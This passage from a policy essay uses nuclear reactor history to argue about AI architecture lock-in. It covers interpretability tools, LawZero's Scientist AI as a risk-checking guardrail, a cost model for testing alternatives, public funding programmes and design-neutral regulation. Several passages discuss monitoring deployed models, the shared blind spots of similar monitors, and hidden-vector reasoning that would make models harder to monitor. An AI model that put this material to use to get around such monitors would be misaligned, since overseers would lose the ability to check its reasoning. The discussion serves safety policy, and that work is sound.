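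### Reading the transformer

The case for a safer alternative also depends on how opaque transformers are. Researchers have generally believed that nobody can understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time, because most neurons mix several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic researchers found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

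If Cammarata is right, researchers have a better starting point than they thought, but much is still unexplained. In a model with 350,000 neurons, the other 10% would be 35,000 neurons. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision.

Some tools translate a layer's activity into words without examining individual neurons. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes in a middle layer affect what the model goes on to write, and averages the results over many passages. If a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state, the lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it identified intermediate steps like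 this more reliably, though they call the work preliminary.

Lindsey says Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring its deployed models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So although transformers are more readable than critics feared in 2022, they are still much less readable than a safety engineer would want.

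### Who would build the alternative?

Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to find out whether a different approach to AI would work better is to invest a similar amount of time and energy in it. LawZero started with $40 million, about five hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, put its staff at about 40 in July. With so little investment, the lack of a prototype is weak evidence against the idea.

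The funding gap isn't clear evidence of lock-in, because customers may prefer agents. A company that wants software to book its travel or fix its code has little use for a system that only estimates probabilities. LawZero's immediate aim is to attach its technology to existing models as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and the surrounding system would allow the installation only if the risk was low enough.

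Used like this, Scientist AI would be engineered safety, an extra component added to a system whose design hasn't changed. It could still be valuable, particularly if it made different mistakes from the model it was checking. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that agreement between different methods is better evidence than agreement between similar ones. A monitor trained the same way as the model might miss the same problems. With Scientist AI as a monitor, the dominant architecture would have adopted a safer idea, much as light-water reactors adopted passive cooling in the AP1000.

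The claim that developers are passing over a safer architecture is untested. There is hardly any evidence for it if "architecture" means the transformer, since both proposals could use a transformer and reasoning in hidden vectors would make models harder to monitor. It is more plausible if "architecture" means the training recipe, because Bengio has identified specific ways in which imitation and reinforcement learning could produce unwanted goals. But nobody has trained a Scientist AI and shown that it avoids such goals while remaining useful.

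## What the reactor case recommends for AI policy

Nobody knows yet whether Scientist AI or any other alternative would be safer than today's models, so governments have to decide how much to spend on finding out. The history of reactors suggests four policies, all of which have drawbacks: funding several designs at once, running medium-sized systems before making large commitments, protecting safety research from people who favour one design, and writing rules that don't assume that design.

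### What a test is worth

Suppose an alternative has a 20% chance of being worth 100 more than the established design. A test costs 10 and reveals whether it really is better. If so, adopting it means catching up with the established design, which costs 5 more for every year that passes before the test. The expected gain from testing in year *t* is

0.2 × (100 − 5*t*) − 10 = 10 − *t*

Testing the alternative is worth 10 at the start, 5 after five years and nothing after ten. From then on it makes sense to leave it untested, even though it still has a one-in-five chance of being better.

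In general, if *p* is the chance of success, *V* the advantage, *K* the cost of the test and *c* the yearly increase in the cost of catching up, testing pays until year

(*V* − *K* / *p*) / *c*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Testing pays until year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 |
| Chance of success is 10% | 0 |
| Chance of success is 40% | 15 |
| Advantage is 50 | 0 |
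| Advantage is 200 | 30 |
| Test costs 20 | 0 |
| Test costs 5 | 15 |
| Catching up costs 10 more each year | 5 |
| Catching up costs 2.5 more each year | 20 |
| Test misses a quarter of good designs | 6.7 |
| Every test also yields ideas worth 4 to the established design | 14 |

Halving the chance of success, halving the advantage or doubling the cost of the test would each remove the case for testing. Nobody has measured that chance or advantage for any AI design, so this kind of calculation can't settle whether a particular project is worth funding. It does show that AI architectures that run on today's chips are better candidates for testing than reactors were, because testing and catching up both cost less.

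The example also shows why companies may test too little. If a company pays all the costs but expects rivals to copy half the advantage, its own *V* is 50, so it only breaks even by testing at the start, even though society would gain 10. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers similarly have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even though everyone would benefit if some of them kept working on a second one. This gap between private and social benefit is the main economic argument for public funding.

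### Several designs at once

Suppose there are many alternatives, each with an independent 20% chance of success, and one success is enough. If a success is worth 100 and each test costs 10, testing four at the start gives a 59% chance that at least one works, for an expected net gain of 59 − 40 = 19. A fifth test would add only about 8 to the expected benefit and cost 10.

Testing designs one at a time and stopping at the first success can be even better. If each test takes a year, trying up to four designs this way has an expected gain of about 26, counting only the delay before each test starts. If each test takes ten years, the expected gain is only 10, because testing is no longer worthwhile by the time the second design can be tried. Funding designs in parallel therefore matters most when tests are slow, as they are for power reactors and new kinds of chip. AI developers, by contrast,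 can try many architectures one after another.

The Atomic Energy Commission funded several types of reactor in parallel. Gillespie and colleagues list experimental reactors of seven types that it started up between 1951 and 1960. The New Atlantis puts the budget for the Commission's five-reactor plan at $200 million over five years, or about $2 billion in 2020 money. Light water still became dominant. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the Commission had narrowed the field before the types competed commercially, and most of the alternatives had only one or two attempts. In Cowan's model, even an ideal planner can drop the best option after a bad trial, so a funder may do better to try three designs several times each than ten designs once.

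One objection to variety is that it divides experience among designs. Because Britain kept changing reactor designs, it built few plants of each and had little to sell abroad. But Britain was building full-size power stations, and a country can test several prototypes and then build only one type in series. The objection is also weaker for AI, where more of what is learned from one design applies to others. Klinger and colleagues also suggest that some variety in research may be dysfunctional. Academics may stick to older methods because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones, and paying them to continue wouldn't preserve a promising alternative.

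Another objection is that governments are bad at choosing which technologies to fund. Milton Shaw's sodium breeder absorbed the money that could have kept other designs going. This is a stronger argument against betting on one alternative than against funding several, but it also shows that an agency in charge of many designs may favour one. Klinger and colleagues expect AI policymakers to face a similar temptation, since the leading technology seems likely to bring the quickest economic results. Officials also know less than applicants about which unusual ideas are good, so they may waste money on weak ones.

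### Who pays for alternatives now

In January 2025 SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, invited proposals for AI beyond transformers, diffusion models and language models (SPRIND 2025). A much larger competition followed, with €125 million for new architectures and training methods. SPRIND excluded incremental improvements to existing architectures. It announced the ten winning teams in July 2026 (SPRIND 2026). Each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs.

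The competition spreads its money over three stages. All ten teams can receive up to €3 million, up to six will get another €8 million, and up to three of those will get €15.5 million more. This limits the money lost on a bad choice, and keeping six teams at the first cut makes it less likely that one poor result will end a good project. The first review comes after only about seven months, which is long enough for many small training runs but probably not for building a new way of learning from scratch.

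Britain is also paying for alternatives. UKRI, the national research funding body, has promised up to £60 million for two university laboratories. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will explore new architectures, including some for widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will look for new ways for AI to learn. The University of Oxford (2026) says BOLD will move beyond training ever larger networks on ever more data. Each laboratory starts with about £8 million, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. In its call for applications, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the UK government told applicants not to duplicate what the leading companies emphasise.

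The United States spends more, but mostly on other goals. Skinner (2026) reports that the first round of the Genesis Mission will share up to $5 billion among 278 projects. These projects will use AI for science rather than look for a replacement for today's AI. Granted AI (2026) puts all federal non-defence spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

| Programme or company | Amount | Purpose |
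| --- | --- | --- |
| UKRI laboratories | Up to £60 million | New architectures and ways of learning |
| SPRIND competition | €125 million over two years | New architectures and training methods |
| Genesis Mission, first round | Up to $5 billion | Using AI in science |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Capital spending, much of it on data centres |

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the four companies' forecasts in the last row and finds that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, about $95 million an hour, they spend the combined British and German budgets in less than three hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because most of the companies' money goes to buildings and equipment, much of it for serving customers. A team with €3 million can afford dozens of small trials, but not a test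 at the size of a leading model, where some weaknesses first appear.

Private investors do fund some unusual ideas. According to SPRIND, three young European AI companies (AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence) have together raised more than $2.7 billion. AMI Labs is developing models that learn how the physical world works instead of mainly predicting text. This funding is evidence against a complete lock-in. But investors will want a profitable product, and a safer one may not be more profitable.

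The European governments' main motive is independence from foreign suppliers. Schieferdecker, a computer scientist in Berlin, similarly argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) that Europe should study alternative AI and computer architectures so that it can still choose between technologies and change suppliers. France developed gas-graphite reactors for a similar reason, but gave them up once its national utility expected American designs to be cheaper. Programmes like these may find a safer design, but the improvements SPRIND lists as examples are in efficiency and continual learning, not safety.

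### Dotson's case for starting small

Taylor Dotson, a social scientist who studies technology, worries that the nuclear industry will again settle on a poor design too early. In *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?*, an exchange of letters with Hochman, he expects companies to converge on the first new reactor that seems to work, because plants are expensive, take years to build and need specialised infrastructure. He wants them to start with very small reactors for places such as military bases and hospitals, and to build larger ones only as they gain experience.

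Dotson had set out the reasoning in a 2020 essay he co-wrote for The New Atlantis, which recommends "intelligent trial and error". This means checking whether people working with a risky technology are prepared to learn about their mistakes before these become serious, and whether they can still choose differently afterwards. American utilities did badly on both. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that the utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the time the first full-size light-water plants were running.

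The essay's model is the Danish wind industry. In the 1970s Denmark, Germany and the United States all tried to develop large turbines quickly through national programmes, and all failed. Meanwhile a Danish carpenter, Christian Riisager, built small turbines from standard parts and had sold more than fifty 22-kilowatt machines by 1980. Other small firms joined in. The government offered investment credits only for turbines that had passed tests at a public facility. Owners and manufacturers shared what they learned in a monthly journal. By 1989 Danish companies were making reliable 500-kilowatt turbines.

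That is an increase of about 23 times in nine years, slightly more than the jump from Britain's prototype advanced gas-cooled reactor to its first commercial ones. The Danes succeeded with a similar increase because they scaled up in steps, with working machines at each size. Their example therefore supports testing intermediate sizes more than going slowly.

Reactors are harder to develop this way than turbines, because a carpenter can't build one in a workshop and a failure can contaminate a town. Thomas Hochman replies to Dotson that the United States had put only one new reactor into service in 25 years, so it needs to get an industry going before it worries about growing too fast. He adds that building reactors is the only way to find out whether costs will fall. Dotson could accept that and still ask for the first reactors to be small. The Department of Energy's recent programme of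 small test reactors is close to what Dotson recommends.

AI developers already follow much of this advice when training models, because they run small versions first. They follow it less when they buy computing capacity years ahead. The reactor case suggests being most careful with investments that would be hard to repurpose, such as data centres full of transformer-only chips. Programmable chips and cancellable contracts keep more options open, but buyers give up some efficiency or pay more.

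The advice to delay is also harder to apply to AI than to reactors, because AI companies have rivals that may not wait. American utilities in the 1960s were regional monopolies, so a utility that waited three years for better cost figures would have kept its customers. An AI company that stops buying chips for three years could lose its market, and a country that makes all its companies wait could fall behind others. Governments can avoid some of this problem by paying for medium-sized tests of alternatives while companies carry on with transformers.

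### Keeping safety research independent

Shaw could cut safety research because he also controlled the money for the reactor he favoured. The Atomic Energy Commission as a whole had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. In AI, the companies that sell the leading models also do much of the research on them, and can change the priorities of that research at any time.

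Public money can give AI researchers some independence from the companies. In June 2026 NSF, the American science funding agency, and the defence research agency DARPA published 15 research challenges for a programme called AI Forge, covering how to understand AI systems, control them and make them robust. University-led teams will do the work, though much of what they study will still be transformers.

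Safety research that applies to only one design can be worthwhile. The LOFT experiment was specific to light-water reactors, but it answered the urgent question of whether emergency cooling would work in reactors that were already running. Nobody would have known the answer if the Commission had spent its whole safety budget on molten salt. A sensible AI research programme would study the models people use now and also reserve some money for comparing them with alternatives, in a budget that advocates of one design can't take away.

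Outside scrutiny can find faults that the official process misses. The New Atlantis describes how Juanita Ellis, a church secretary, challenged the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. A former engineer at the plant told her about defective pipe supports after his managers had dismissed the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found nothing seriously wrong, but a licensing board sided with Ellis and required a new inspection, which found more than 5,000 defective supports. The essay says her campaign delayed the plant by six years and links this to a rise in its cost from $780 million to $11 billion. Much of that increase probably had other causes, because plants without such a determined opponent also went far over budget. A later manager gave her group access to the plant at 48 hours' notice and a seat on its safety board. AI companies could give outside researchers similar access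 before a dispute starts, which should cost less than reopening a finished design.

### Rules that leave room for other designs

Keeping AI rules neutral between designs is easier than rewriting the reactor rules was, because few AI rules exist yet. Klinger and colleagues suggest penalising failures, environmental damage and heavy use of personal data, whatever method a company uses. Such penalties would also give companies a reason to try less harmful alternatives. They work best for harms that regulators can measure afterwards, and badly for a rare catastrophe, because the penalty may come too late.

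A rule that favours one design can still be right if that design has a valuable safety feature, such as reasoning that people can read. A law that required developers to monitor written reasoning would put models that reason in hidden vectors at a disadvantage, which could be good while nobody can read those vectors reliably. Regulators could avoid banning such models forever by requiring that outsiders be able to check a model's reasoning, and accepting any method that passes the same tests as reading text. The developer of a new design would then have to prove that its method works, as the designer of a pebble-bed reactor has to prove that coated fuel can do the job of a containment building.
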